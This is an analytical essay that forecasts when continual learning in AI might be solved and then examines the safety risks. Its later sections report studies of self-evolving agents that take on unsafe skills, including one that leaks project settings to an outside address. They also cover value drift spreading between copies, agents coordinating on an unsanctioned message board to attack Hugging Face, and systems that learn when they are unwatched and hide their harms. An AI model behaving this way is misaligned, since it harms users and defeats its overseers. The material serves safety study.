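OpenAI's results for longer tasks support the trend more. In March its agents completed 23% of tasks of two to four hours, and in October 35% of tasks of four to eight hours. At these low success rates, the length of task they could handle more than doubled in seven months. Agents seem to have improved more at long tasks, which they still usually fail, than at doing short ones reliably. The success rate needed depends on the use. One success in three may be enough for a researcher who can easily check the result, but not for an accounts office.

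Part of the gap also arises because the figures measure different people's time. METR counts the hours a generally skilled person new to the problem would need. OpenAI's and Google's figures are closer to the hours their own specialists would need, and those specialists can be up to ten times as fast. Naam acknowledges this and adds that METR and the *AI 2027* forecasters had expected some such difference. Adjusting for a full factor of ten would leave only a threefold or fourfold gap. The AI Futures group could also reply that by August it had already shifted most of the weight in its forecasts from time horizons to coding uplift. But its uplift estimates come from surveys and private judgement, while Naam's figures come from records of real tasks.

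That factor of ten suggests that poor learning on the job might explain much of the gap. An engineer who has spent years with a company's code finishes in 16 minutes what might take a skilled newcomer more than two hours. Some of that advantage is expertise in the field, which developers can train into a model beforehand. The rest is knowledge of the company's code and of what colleagues have already tried. Even a skilled agent cannot build up that knowledge without effective continual learning.

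Other explanations fit too. Real requests are often vague and their results hard to check, and models are weak at such work even when it requires little local knowledge. METR's November tests included scoring philosophical arguments, for example, and the models did worse than people, according to Newsroom America. OpenAI's agents succeed far more often at monitoring training runs than at writing the code that serves models to users. Writing that code probably requires more knowledge of a particular system, but it is also harder programming. OpenAI could test whether missing experience explains the gap by giving one group of agents a well-kept record of a project and another group only the task. If the first group closed most of the gap with the specialists, missing experience would be the main cause. Until someone publishes such a comparison, poor learning is a plausible cause of an unknown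 part of the gap.

### Forecasts from computing power

An older family of models starts from the computing power that training would require. Ajeya Cotra's 2020 report on "biological anchors" estimated this partly by comparison with the human brain, then asked when a developer could afford it. If training needs $C_{\text{needed}}$, the largest training runs now use $C_{\text{now}}$, and the amount grows by a factor $g$ each year, the wait in years is

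$$t=\frac{\log(C_{\text{needed}}/C_{\text{now}})}{\log g}$$

If effective compute grows tenfold a year, a system that needs 1,000 times today's amount is three years away, and one that needs a million times today's amount is six years away. A thousandfold error in the estimated requirement therefore moves the date by only three years, provided that growth continues at this rate and that enough compute would produce the system at all.

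The second condition is the weak point in forecasts of systems that keep learning. If fixed models cannot learn a job at any size, no value of $C_{\text{needed}}$ is correct for present methods. A better method could lower the requirement by a factor that nobody can estimate today.

In their review for RAND, which language models largely drafted and the researchers checked and revised, Sarma and colleagues find that forecasting models of this kind now place AGI in the 2030s. They think some of the inputs have real predictive value, since trends in computing power follow from the economics of chips and performance has improved quite regularly as training runs have grown. They are less confident in the forecasts built on those inputs. Few long-range forecasts have reached their dates, so nobody knows how well the methods are calibrated. Leading benchmarks often stop being useful within two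 years because AI systems reach the maximum score, and few independent researchers have tested the influential forecasting models. Sarma and colleagues want outsiders to challenge the core assumptions and publish how much the results change. Such tests matter because one disputed input moved the date in the uplift calculation by two years.

They also think that the shift towards earlier dates means more because surveys, markets and compute-based models all show it. This is true only to the extent that the methods are independent. People who answer surveys or bet on markets have seen METR's chart, and the AI Futures model used it directly. The review also largely assumes that investment in AI will continue, which surveys and trend lines can't guarantee.

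### Where a curve bends

Growth in AI capabilities has already sped up once because of a new method. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* finds a clear acceleration on several measures, apparently at the time of the first reasoning models in 2024. Developers train these models by reinforcement learning to work through a problem before answering. A forecast that extended the trend from 2019 to 2023 would have missed the acceleration. Epoch AI adds that the gains may be narrower than the measures suggest, since programming and mathematics suit this training unusually well.

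Effective continual learning could bend the curve in the same way, but it might not. METR's tasks contain little that an agent could learn from previous work in the same place, so the ability might barely change the measured time horizon. It might also come through small improvements that continue an existing trend. Its absence would be just as hard to see in the chart. If technical skill doubled every few months but learning on the job did not improve, the time horizon on self-contained tasks would keep rising while agents in offices stalled on work that depends on experience.

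A rising score also doesn't show how a model acquired the skill. Patel quotes the AI researcher Beren Millidge, who argues that much of the progress on benchmarks comes from billions of dollars paid to experts for questions and example answers in exactly the areas tested. A person hired for a job doesn't need such a collection first. If Millidge is right, part of the trend reflects how much developers spend on preparing models for particular work, and extending the trend assumes they will keep spending.

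Forecasters would need results from several generations of models on the same test, with each model tested both with and without accumulated experience, to extrapolate a trend in learning itself. The leaderboard that Asawa and colleagues keep could provide these results once it includes newer models.

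## Forecasts of a research breakthrough from past cases

No benchmark yet tracks how well several generations of models learn on the job, so forecasters have no trend to extrapolate. One alternative is to treat a solution to this problem as a discovery that might come in any year, and estimate its chance from how long this and similar problems have stayed open. This method needs little information, but its answer depends heavily on what the forecaster decides to count.

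### The hazard rate

The hazard rate, λ, is the chance per unit of time that an event happens, given that it has not happened yet. If λ stays constant, the chance that the event happens within $t$ years is

$$P(\text{by } t) = 1 - e^{-\lambda t}$$

With λ at 0.1 a year, the chance of the event is about 10% within one year, 26% within three and 63% within ten. It never reaches 100%, because each year's risk applies only to cases where the event hasn't happened yet. λ is a rate, not a probability, as the statistics tutorial *Describing Continuous-Time Event Occurrence Data* explains, so it can be larger than 1. For example, a bus that comes every ten minutes on average has a hazard rate of six an hour.

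Forecasters can estimate λ for a repeating event from how often it has happened. *A time-invariant version of Laplace's rule* (Sevilla and Erdil, 2022) gives the example of Chile, which had 14 earthquakes of magnitude 8 or more between 1906 and 2022, or about 0.12 a year. But a research problem is solved only once, so forecasters have to estimate λ from how long the problem has gone unsolved, or from other problems that seem similar.

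### Thirty-seven years, or a few doublings

Researchers described catastrophic forgetting in 1989, so the problem has been open for about 37 years. Several methods reduce it, but nobody has shown that a leading model can keep learning for months without losing earlier abilities.

Sevilla and Erdil derive a rule for cases like this. They treat λ as unknown and average over its possible values, giving high values less weight the longer the wait has been. After $T$ years without success, the chance of no success in the next $t$ years is

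$$\int_0^\infty T e^{-\lambda T}\, e^{-\lambda t}\, d\lambda = \frac{T}{T+t}$$

This is past time divided by the sum of past and future time. For forgetting, it gives a 37/40 chance that the problem is still open in three years, and a 3/40 chance, or 7.5%, that somebody solves it by then.

Counting years assumes that a year of research in the early 1990s contributed as much as a year now. Suppose the forecaster counts research effort instead, and the total since 1989 doubles every two years. In three years the total will be $2^{1.5} \approx 2.83$ times what it is today. Effort up to today will then be 1/2.83, or 35%, of the total, so the chance of a solution within those three years is 65%.

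| What the forecaster counts | Chance of a solution by the end of 2029 |
|---|---|
| Years | 7.5% |
| Total research effort, growing 11% a year | 27% |
| Total research effort, doubling every two years | 65% |
| Total computing power, growing fourfold a year | 98% |

All four rows apply the same rule to the same fact, that nobody has solved the problem yet. In the last three, the result depends only on the growth rate, not on the 37 years. Few people would defend the last row, because most of that computing power goes into training larger fixed models.

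The problem's history can be used to check whether the rule should count years or research effort. If effort had doubled every two years since 2011, the problem would have had only a 0.6% chance of staying open until now under the rule. Counting years instead, the chance would have been 22/37, or 59%. So either effort grew much more slowly than that for most of the period, or extra effort achieved less than the rule implies. Effort growth of 11% a year fits the record better, since the problem would then have had a 21% chance of staying open.

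In *Semi-Informative Priors Over AI Timelines*, a 2021 report on when AGI might arrive, Davidson measures growth in effort by percentage, so going from 1,000 to 2,000 researcher-years counts as much as going from 10,000 to 20,000. Davidson's reasons are that nobody knows the required effort to within a factor of ten, and that the number of researchers grew exponentially in the twentieth century while technology advanced at a roughly constant rate. If effort on forgetting has always doubled every two years, there have been 18.5 doublings so far, with 1.5 more in the next three years, so the chance of a breakthrough in that time is again 7.5%. But if effort grew by 11% a year until now, there have been only about 5.6 doublings, and a switch to doubling every two years would raise the chance to 21%.

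The forecast therefore depends on whether work on this problem has recently started to grow faster, which it probably has. Khoja and Hiscott (2025) report in *AGI's Last Bottlenecks* that the leading AI companies now give it substantial attention and resources, and the chief executives of several have named memory as a priority. However, nobody has published a count of the researchers involved. Around 20% seems easier to defend than either 7.5% or 65%.

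The rule can produce forecasts that are too high or too low. *Limitations of Laplace's rule of succession* points out that the older rule, which Sevilla and Erdil adapted, tends to overestimate the chance of unprecedented events. The older rule also ignores improvements in technology that make success more likely over time. Sevilla and Erdil accept that their version is still too optimistic when there is good reason to expect a long wait. In 1991, two years after researchers described forgetting, their version would have given a 60% chance of a solution by 1994.

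### Which past cases resemble this one

A forecaster can correct for that optimism by looking at how long comparable problems took. Davidson lists 11 ambitious technologies and advances that whole scientific fields set out to achieve, with a median time to completion of 75 years. Someone who had expected about a 75-year wait in 1989 would now put the chance of a solution within three years at

$$\frac{3}{75+37+3} \approx 2.6\%$$

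Most of the aims on Davidson's list are more ambitious than preventing forgetting, so 75 years may be too long. But the list contains only successes, which makes research look quicker than it is. Davidson allows for this by also using a lower estimate.

Mathematics has better data. Bergal's *Resolutions of mathematical conjectures over time* describes a collection of conjectures from Wikipedia and how long each stayed open. Half were still open after about 117 years, and the data fit a constant hazard rate of about 0.6% a year, or 1.8% over three years. With a constant rate, an old conjecture is as likely to be resolved next year as a new one, whereas the rule of Sevilla and Erdil lowers the chance as the wait gets longer. Bergal notes that people may remember old conjectures mainly because somebody solved them, and that especially hard ones become famous. A bigger problem with the comparison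 is that a conjecture is either resolved or open, while AI models can improve gradually, forgetting a little less each year.

AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015), last substantially updated in 2020, looked for sudden jumps in 38 technological trends. It measured each jump in years of progress at the earlier rate. If a quantity had been rising by two units a year and then rose by 200 in five years, that was 100 years of progress in five, a jump of 95 years. Ten events clearly produced jumps of more than a century. Nuclear weapons, for example, delivered roughly 7,000 years of progress in energy per weight of explosive. Such jumps occurred at a rate of about 0.001 per trend per year, which implies a chance of about 0.3% per trend over three years, even though the researchers chose trends that looked likely to contain them.

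That 0.3% is a poor estimate for continual learning, because a breakthrough need not produce a sudden jump of a century's worth of progress on any measure. AlexNet, the 2012 image-recognition network that helped start the AI boom, did not improve error rates by even ten years' worth of progress, although the comparison had only two earlier years of data. Chess programs showed no such jump between 1984 and 2018. The study is better evidence of how an advance is likely to look than of when it will come.

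Some forecasters try to count the insights still missing. They list the major advances so far, guess what share of the necessary total these make up, and project the rate forward. Andrej Karpathy's remark that continual learning is "three or four or five" big papers away can serve as an example. If relevant papers arrive at an average rate of $r$ a year, the chance of at least $k$ within $t$ years is

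$$1-\sum_{j=0}^{k-1}\frac{e^{-rt}(rt)^j}{j!}$$

At a rate of one such paper a year, the chance of finding all the missing ideas within three years is 58% if three are missing, 35% if four are, and 18% if five are. The chance therefore varies threefold across Karpathy's range, even with the rate fixed. People also rarely know how many ideas a problem needs until they have solved it. Davidson tested models in which several steps must succeed in order, and found that after a few decades they gave chances within a factor of two of the simple model's, because they don't specify how many steps are left and there might be only one.

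Recent advances in machine learning are the closest comparison, because they involve the same companies and methods. Khoja and Hiscott sort advances into routine research, "standard breakthroughs" such as the first reasoning models in 2024, and paradigm shifts such as pretrained transformers, the network design behind today's language models. They think continual learning needs a standard breakthrough. Suppose we count three major advances: the transformer in 2017, GPT-3's in-context learning in 2020 and reasoning models in 2024. For a count that starts with the first success, Sevilla and Erdil's formula gives the chance of at least one more in three years as

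$$1-\left(1+\frac{3}{9}\right)^{-3} \approx 58\%$$

The next advance might be about something else entirely. If one in four would be about persistent learning, the chance falls to about 21%.

This class fits best but has the weakest data, so the "one in four" figure is a guess. The class contains only three cases, chosen with hindsight, and people disagree about how large an advance each one was. The Centre for Future Generations' *No, deep learning is probably not hitting a wall* calls the arrival of reasoning models a paradigm shift, while Khoja and Hiscott put it one category lower.

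### A breakthrough or a slow improvement

All these calculations assume that somebody will solve the problem at a particular moment. Patel doubted this in December 2025. He compared continual learning to in-context learning, which GPT-3 demonstrated impressively and developers have kept improving since. He expected a company to release something in 2026 that it called continual learning, and thought human-level learning might take another five to ten years. Cursor's live training of Composer, made public three months later, roughly fits his first prediction, though Cursor calls it real-time reinforcement learning. Patel has since moved his forecasts for AI in general much earlier.

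Patel also expected no company to gain a lasting lead from a breakthrough. Users would soon figure out how a new feature worked, and rivals would copy and improve it. Learning from use would bring smaller returns as it spread, since the millionth AI consultant would probably learn little that the others had not.

Khoja and Hiscott partly disagree. They argue that long-term memory needs a breakthrough, perhaps lasting updates to the weights, but that ordinary research can close nearly every other gap between current models and a well-educated adult. Khoja gives a 50% chance that a public model will score above 95% on the Hendrycks group's definition of AGI by the end of 2028, and 80% by the end of 2030. Memory storage is worth 10 points, so a system scoring above 95% must earn more than half of them. The forecast therefore implies at least a 50% chance of substantial progress on memory within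 about three years of October 2025. Its hazard rate is about 0.22 a year until the end of 2028 and 0.46 a year over the next two years, so the yearly chance rises with time, unlike under the rule based on past waiting.

Judging by reasoning models, both views can be right. The first reasoning model had a clear release date, and its successors were much better. A forecast of continual learning should likewise separate the first convincing version from the version that meets the forecaster's standard. Suppose the first convincing version has a hazard rate of 0.3 a year and then needs two more years of improvement to meet the standard. The chance of getting the first version within three years is 59%, but the chance of getting the improved one is only 26%, because the first would have to arrive within a year.

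If progress is entirely gradual, people may never agree on when the breakthrough happened. *35 Thoughts About AGI and 1 About GPT-5* contrasts hard problems that yield to a sudden insight with those that yield only to long effort, after which it can be hard to be sure the original obstacle is gone. The research on forgetting so far looks more like long effort. For instance, sparse memory finetuning greatly reduced the forgetting of facts, but that result didn't settle whether it would work for skills. Gradual progress would also make forecasting from past cases less necessary, since repeated tests would eventually give forecasters a trend to extend.

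### When AI does the research

Historical base rates mostly come from problems that people worked on without much help from AI. In May 2026 an OpenAI model disproved the unit distance conjecture, a geometry problem open since 1946, according to The Decoder's *AI keeps cracking unsolved math problems, and mathematicians have mixed feelings*. A year earlier, the conjecture had been open for 79 years, so the rule based on calendar time would have given it a 1/80 chance of being resolved within a year.

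One such case proves little, because the conjecture was one of hundreds of open problems associated with the mathematician Paul Erdős, and at 0.6% a year a few of those would be resolved every year anyway. Human effort on them was also growing. Quanta Magazine (2026) describes Wouter van Doorn, who works for a customer-support company and took six months' leave to concentrate on mathematics, partly because he saw how capable language models were becoming. He became one of the most active contributors to a website about the Erdős problems.

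A list of problems fixed in advance is a better test. Six of the Millennium Prize problems were open at the start of 2026. Within the year, The New York Times reported that OpenAI's agents had solved Navier–Stokes, and Zvi's newsletter reported a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that Claude had helped to find. At Bergal's rate, the expected number of solutions that year was 0.036, and the chance of two or more was about one in 1,600. Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026) reports that by April, models had also solved over half of the First Proof problems, a set of less famous research questions in mathematics, with varying amounts of human help. Bergal's rate no longer describes mathematics, and the change was quick. An earlier Scientific American article about the Erdős problems, written when models were already useful research assistants, judged AI "nowhere near"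 solving major open problems.

Navier–Stokes also shows how much calendar time and total working time can differ. The 88 hours that OpenAI reported are less than four days, but with 10,000 agents they amount to as many as 880,000 agent-hours, or about 440 years of full-time work. Whether an agent-hour equals a researcher's hour is debatable, but no rule based on calendar time would account for the difference.

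A forecaster can adjust the estimate for forgetting to account for AI speeding up research. If research goes twice as fast, roughly the speed-up METR found at Anthropic, the next three years count as six, and the chance of a breakthrough in that time rises from 7.5% to 6/43, or 14%. If research goes ten times as fast, the three years count as 30, and the chance is 30/67, or 45%.

AI may speed up research on continual learning less than it speeds up mathematics. A proof checker can confirm a result within hours, but showing that an AI editor keeps improving over six months takes six months. Experiments on small models are much quicker, so AI could try far more remedies for forgetting than people have. Some of those remedies would fail at full scale, and finding out which would take computing power and time.

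### Mixing the methods

Nobody knows which clock or reference class is right, so a careful forecaster gives each a weight. Davidson did this for the chance of AGI by 2036. Counting calendar years gave a central estimate of 4%, counting researcher-years gave 8% and counting computing power gave 15%. Each got a weight of 30%, and the remaining 10% went to the possibility that AGI can't be built:

$$0.3\times4\% + 0.3\times8\% + 0.3\times15\% + 0.1\times0\% \approx 8\%$$

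Few forecasters would accept Davidson's 8% estimate today. He deliberately left out evidence about how close AI systems already were, so the estimate was a starting point for people to adjust. Models that use more of that evidence can produce very different estimates. In a comparison by Epoch AI, the biological anchors model gives a 47% chance of transformative AI by 2050, while Davidson's central estimate for AGI was 20% by 2100.

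The same approach works for continual learning, with expert opinion and trend-based forecasts included. The figures below for those two are rough judgements, since few published forecasts are about continual learning itself. Another forecaster might reasonably choose different weights.

| Method | Chance by the end of 2029 | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Years the problem has been open | 7.5% | 15% |
| Recent breakthroughs in machine learning | 21% | 25% |
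| Expert judgement | 40% | 30% |
| Trends and models of AI progress | 55% | 30% |

The weighted total is about 35%. The calendar-based figure gets the least weight because similar reasoning failed badly in mathematics. It still gets some weight because forgetting has remained unsolved through several waves of optimism about AI, and a solution may be harder to test than a proof. Tripling the calendar-based figure's weight and shrinking the others in proportion lowers the total only to 25%.

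Adding more methods does not necessarily improve the forecast, because expert judgement and trend forecasts rest partly on the same evidence. Sarma and colleagues recommend combining several imperfect signals rather than relying on any single measure, and want monitoring that can detect sudden changes as well as extend trends.

The weights should change as results come in. Davidson multiplies each weight by the probability its method gave to what happened, then rescales the weights to add up to 100%. If there were no solution by the end of 2027, and each method's probability of a solution were spread evenly over the three years, the weight on trend models would fall only from 30% to 28%. A single year without a solution is therefore weak evidence about which method is right. A jump in how much models improve with experience, or a long run of failed attempts by automated researchers, would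 be much stronger evidence.

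## How the sources of danger would change

The chance that somebody solves continual learning by the end of 2029 is about 35%, which is high enough to ask what would become more dangerous if they did. Much of the danger would stay the same. People could misuse a learning system just as they can misuse a fixed model, and a model released with bad aims would be dangerous whether or not it kept learning. Claude Mythos 5 attacked a real software project without continual learning.

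The closest thing to a new hazard is that a system's aims could shift after its developer has finished shaping them. A fixed model can also drift during a long session, but its next session starts from the same weights. *How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?* describes three ways a lasting shift could happen: the work itself could train the system, the system could reason its way to different values, or copies could pass values to one another. All three are much more dangerous if updates are unbounded, hard to read and widely shared.

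### When the job does the training

A developer that post-trains a model chooses the exercises, so it can remove those that reward cheating and add others that reward honesty. A system that keeps learning would get much of its training from the work its users gave it, and that training would favour whatever behaviour succeeded. People change in this way too. Lawyers who bill by the hour can become less honest about how they spend their time, and salespeople often get better at manipulating others. Subramani and colleagues point to a 2026 experiment in which researchers trained an agent to help a simulated student with homework while avoiding the usual signs of AI writing, so an agent that did well had learned to help somebody deceive a teacher.

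Nobody can yet predict how far such a lesson would spread beyond the job. Researchers have found that training a model to write insecure code can make it behave badly in unrelated areas, an effect called emergent misalignment.

The best objection is that developers could supplement what a model learns on the job with some character training, meaning practice in behaving like the assistant they intended, before releasing each update. Cursor already trains, tests and releases Composer every five hours, and could add character training to that cycle. A small test of a similar idea had modest results. In *Your Agent May Misevolve*, Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025) gave a short round of safety training to a model that had trained itself on programming problems of its own making. Its share of safe answers rose from 59.5% to 62.75%, still below the level before it trained itself. But the model was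 small, and it received one round of safety training at the end rather than a little with every update.

### Experiments on agents that change themselves

*Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* (Chen, Feng and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 683 papers on agents that rewrite their own notes, tools or weights. It concluded that a harmless lesson can become unsafe when the agent keeps it longer, gives it more authority or applies it more widely than its origin justifies. For example, the advice to choose the fastest option even if it costs more is harmless as a remark on a web page and useful as one customer's preference, but expensive as a rule for every purchase.

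Experience from harmless work can make agents less safe. In *On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents*, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had agents complete ordinary tasks on websites and in simulated households, and store short lessons from them. For each new task, the software retrieved the three most relevant lessons, and the models' weights never changed. When the agents were then given harmful requests, all seven models were less safe on all three benchmarks if they had gathered experience beforehand. When agents kept adding lessons as they worked, the share of harmful browser requests they carried out rose from 37% to 51% for GPT-4o and from 17% to 22% for Claude Sonnet 4.5.

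Longer prompts can also make models behave worse, so the researchers replaced the lessons with extra instructions of the same length. GPT-4o then carried out 38% of the requests and Claude 17%, almost the same as at the start, so the lessons themselves had caused the worse behavior. They recorded how to complete tasks but not when to refuse. Instructions for lighting a fire, for example, are fine in one household task and dangerous in another. Agents that also stored experience of refusing harmful requests were safer, but began to refuse harmless ones.

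Shao and colleagues found a larger effect in a programming agent. It refused 99.4% of requests for harmful code before it had any accumulated experience, but only 54.4% after three rounds of summarising strategies from ordinary programming problems. Telling the agent to treat its memories as references and make its own decision raised the refusal rate to 66.9%, recovering about a quarter of the loss.

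The same researchers simulated 100 rounds of customer service and tested the agent every ten rounds. Its behaviour was stable until round 60, when it suddenly collapsed. According to the logs, the agent had granted an unreasonable refund a few rounds earlier and received a high rating, after which it associated refunds with high ratings. Models that trained themselves by changing their weights became less safe gradually, over 200 steps. Periodic checks would probably catch a gradual decline, but a sudden one can happen between two checks and affect every customer until the next. In another test, a medical agent was given records in which reassurance had worked well, and it told a person who had been shot to take deep breaths. The researchers wrote those records by hand, so the test shows what an agent may do with misleading experience but not how often it would collect such experience on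 its own.

A third experiment tracked individual bad lessons from the tasks where agents learned them into later work. In *Practice Makes Unsafe*, Mao, Zhao and colleagues (2026) gave agents nine malicious tasks mixed with nine related harmless ones, and let them save reusable skills. The researchers then cleared everything except the skills and gave the agents three more harmless tasks. In their example, a user asks a programming agent to add an automatic step that sends a project's private settings to an outside address, and to save this as the standard procedure. Many tasks later, somebody asks only for the standard set-up of a new project, and the agent includes the step that leaks the settings.

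The researchers tried 21 combinations of agents and learning methods. All 21 wrote unsafe skills, and 15 went on to do harm in the new session. The other six did not, because a saved skill does nothing until an agent retrieves and follows it. On average, the agents did harm in 13.1% of the final tasks, compared with 1.5% when harmless work replaced the malicious tasks.

Zhao and colleagues found that harmless experience was enough, but they tested agents on harmful requests, whereas Mao and colleagues tested them on harmless ones. Harmless experience seems to make agents readier to go along with a bad request, but it rarely makes them do harm that nobody asked for. However, in a separate test of two combinations, the agents did harm in 16.0% of the final tasks even without any malicious exposure, compared with 35.3% after the first three malicious tasks.

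Mao and colleagues also tested safeguards on one agent with two learning methods:

| Safeguard | Final tasks with harm | Final tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 21.3% | 53.3% |
| Keep or drop skills by usefulness alone | 8.0% | 72.0% |
| SafeEvolve: check skills when the agent writes and reuses them | 4.0% | 40.7% |
| SafeEvolve-UP: the same, with protection for useful steps | 5.3% | 52.0% |

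The researchers recommend the last two. Yet removing useless skills eliminated more than half the harm and let the agents complete the most work. Each percentage comes from 150 tasks, so the gap between 8.0% and 4.0% is six tasks. All the agents in the study ran on one model, MiniMax-M2.7, and a stronger model might notice more bad skills.

These experiments are good evidence that experience can undo some of a developer's safety training, but weaker evidence about the agent's goals. An agent may follow a bad skill without having a bad goal, and deleting the skill may be enough to fix the behavior. How often deletion works is less clear. Chen and colleagues found that few studies check whether everything derived from a bad lesson is gone, or whether the problem returns once the agent resumes learning.

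### Reasoning towards different values

None of those three experiments tested whether an agent would revise its goals by thinking about them. One form of this is what the AI researcher Richard Ngo calls value systematization, in which an agent comes to see its many values as special cases of a few simpler and broader ones. Some philosophers have started with ordinary moral intuitions and in this way become utilitarians, who care mainly about maximising welfare. The result may be admirable, such as concern for animals, or monstrous, such as the conclusion that the surest way to end suffering is to kill everyone who could suffer.

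Subramani and colleagues give several reasons why an AI system might examine its values. A model trained to be helpful, harmless and honest will meet cases in which it can't be all three, and may rank one above the others. Developers may also want the model to reflect on its values. In its constitution for Claude, a statement of how the model should behave and why, Anthropic hopes that Claude will endorse its core values after careful thought. A model may also have to judge what people would want in unfamiliar situations, because nobody has given it instructions for them.

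A change of belief can have the same effect. The philosopher Derek Parfit came to believe that personal identity is nothing more than psychological continuity. He inferred that there is no sharp boundary between a person's future self and other people, so it makes little sense to care greatly about one's future self and not at all about others. An AI system that valued conscious welfare and later decided that consciousness was an illusion would have to work out what, if anything, to value instead.

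Fixed models can reason like this too, but they lose the conclusion when the session ends. A learning system could save it, build on it the next day and eventually act on a long chain of such conclusions that no person had followed.

But thinking about how to reach a goal doesn't require asking whether the goal is worth reaching, just as an accountant can improve her methods for thirty years without doubting the value of bookkeeping. Subramani and colleagues answer that planning involves questioning intermediate goals and that the habit may extend to higher ones, though they accept that this extension is less obvious. Eight of nine safety researchers in their survey expected learning systems to reflect on their goals, but only three of seven expected the first transformative ones to drift significantly as a result. One thought that reflection would come mainly from conflicts between goals,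 in which case a system with a single settled goal would have little reason to change.

The case for large drift relies mostly on the analogy with philosophers, but most human utilitarians still behave much like their neighbours. If a system had to store its conclusions in plain language, people or monitoring software could also notice a worrying one before it had much effect.

### Values that spread between copies

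Copies of today's models mostly influence one another through people. Some chatbot personas have persuaded users to post prompts online that recreate the same persona in other people's chats. Copies of a system that keeps learning could influence one another more directly, because developers would probably let them share a memory or a stream of weight updates so that a thousand copies don't have to discover the same thing separately. A value that developed in one copy could then spread to the rest.

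Alex Mallen of Redwood Research argues that this process would favour dangerous values. Unlike a copy that cares only about today's invoices, a copy that wants long-term influence has a reason to write its values into the shared memory, because future copies would then work towards the same ends. So even if influence-seeking values were rare at first, they could be overrepresented in what the copies passed on.

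Agents in 2026 already share some state. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that in July about 1,200 OpenAI agents that were meant to be isolated from one another communicated on an unsanctioned message board, and about 700 of them joined an attack on the AI platform Hugging Face. Chen and colleagues treat the incident as a related case, not as direct evidence of agents changing themselves.

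A shared memory also gives the developer a single place to screen what copies add, record where each entry came from and restore an earlier version. This is probably the best answer to Mallen, and it works better for text than for opaque weight updates. Even with text, though, one survey respondent expected there to be so much that human reviewers could miss blatant signals between copies. Text is also easier to copy than weights. If everything that makes an agent distinctive is in a folder of files, the agent could start another like itself elsewhere by copying the folder, without stealing any weights.

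### Ten thousand copies for one week

Sharing would also make systems more capable, perhaps quickly. Patel credits Beren Millidge with the idea that specialised agents might do their jobs and bring what they learned back to a central model. The model would train on all of it in batches, and the next agents would start with the combined knowledge.

Suppose 10,000 copies work around the clock for a week. They accumulate

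$$10{,}000 \times 168 = 1.68\ \text{million hours}$$

At 2,000 hours to a working year, that is 840 years of experience. Much of it would be repetition, however, and Patel suggests that returns might follow a power law in the number of copies. If one copy learns one unit in a week, $N$ copies would then learn

$$L(N) = N^{\alpha}$$

where $\alpha$ is 1 if no lesson repeats and smaller if many do. Nobody has measured $\alpha$, and it makes an enormous difference:

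| $\alpha$ | What 10,000 copies learn, relative to one | Equivalent experience gained in a week |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10,000 times as much | 840 working years |
| 0.5 | 100 times as much | 8.4 working years |
| 0.25 | 10 times as much | About 10 months |

If the copies learned as much per hour as people do, which they currently don't, even the lowest figure would be about 40 times what a person gains in a working week.

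Pooling helps most with rare events. If a situation has a one in 10,000 chance of coming up in a copy's working week, the chance that at least one of 10,000 copies meets it is

$$1-\left(1-\frac{1}{10{,}000}\right)^{10{,}000} \approx 63\%$$

A single copy would wait 192 years on average. The same calculation applies to bad lessons. In the simulated customer service, one undeserved refund that received a high rating was enough to spoil the agent's behavior. A pool of 10,000 copies would meet such rare accidents most weeks, and its safety would depend on whether the central training filtered out the bad lessons.

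Running more copies of an agent doesn't shorten the wait for slow results, such as whether a client is still satisfied after six months. The central model must also combine lessons from thousands of jobs without forgetting or confusing them, and customers may refuse to let a supplier reuse what an agent learned from their files. If rivals soon copied the method, as Patel expects, the company with the most customers would have the most experience to pool.

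### An abrupt advance on little computing power

Pooled learning would still need many copies, many customers and a lot of hardware. *Foom & Doom 1* (Byrnes, 2025) describes a route to superintelligence that needs none of these. Byrnes expects that language models will never reach superintelligence, and that a different design, closer to the human brain's learning algorithm, will reach it very suddenly.

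Byrnes's main evidence is the brain. The cortex consists of roughly 100 million similar units, and he regards it as more or less one general learning algorithm. People invented farming, science and rockets with the same brain design. He concludes that a fairly simple method of this kind exists and that researchers have not found it yet. He guesses that a system using it could train from scratch to human level on about one gaming graphics card.

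He also expects that getting from the first impressive version to superintelligence would take very little work, perhaps 0 to 30 person-years of research over 0 to 2 years. The scenario *AI 2027* assumes millions of person-years for the same step. Language models became useful quickly by imitating human text, but he thinks this also ties them to what people already know. A brain-like system would have to reach human level unaided, as DeepMind's AlphaZero did when it learned chess and Go by playing against itself. The learning method that got it there should take it further with more training. Developers could then make it faster and larger, and merge what separate copies had learned.

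If Byrnes is right, tens of thousands of groups could afford to build such a system, and the public would probably not see a weaker product first. People would also get no warning from forecasts based on language models. In 2025 he estimated that this kind of AI was probably 5 to 25 years away.

Byrnes thinks such a valuable method could still be undiscovered. He admits that sudden breakthroughs of this size are rare, but points to the Riemann hypothesis, which was still unsolved when he wrote despite a million-dollar prize. Language models might find the better learning algorithm, in which case the companies with the most agents and computers would probably have it first. Byrnes expected language models to remain ordinary research tools, comparable to a search engine, though AI's mathematical results of 2026 make that look too modest. He cares less about who makes the discovery than about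 what follows it.

Critics in the discussion of his essay thought that the new design would probably work badly before it worked well, as most technologies do, and that its first good version would use a lot of computing power. One gave about a 3% chance that a small team with little hardware would go from an unimpressive system to superintelligence within two weeks. The same critic gave a roughly 10% chance of a sudden jump, worth at least two years of progress, before AI can fully automate AI research, and thought that safety researchers underrated this possibility.

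Byrnes does not defend his hardware estimate in the essay, and he presents the figure of 0 to 30 person-years as a guess. Progress on forgetting has so far been gradual, but it comes from the kind of system he considers a dead end, so it is weak evidence of how his would develop. A probability of a few per cent seems reasonable for the extreme version, and a much higher one for a less extreme jump that is still faster than anyone is ready for.

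### Understanding the situation better

If AI systems understood their situation better, they would cause less harm in some cases. Claudius would not have promised to deliver orders while wearing a blazer, and an agent that checked facts for itself would be harder to trick into issuing a fraudulent refund or carrying out a cyberattack. If Mythos 5 attacked a real project because it really believed the target was a simulation, better understanding would have prevented the attack.

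The same ability would make a system with bad aims more effective. It could work out who reads its reports, which permissions it has and when nobody is watching. Suppose, for illustration, that 90 of every 100 harmful incidents come from misreading a situation and 10 from bad aims. If better understanding halved the incidents from misreading and doubled those from bad aims, the total would fall from 100 to 65, but the share caused by bad aims would rise from 10% to 31%. Those incidents would also be harder to detect because the system would have reason to hide them. A fall in accidents would therefore be poor evidence that a system was becoming safe.

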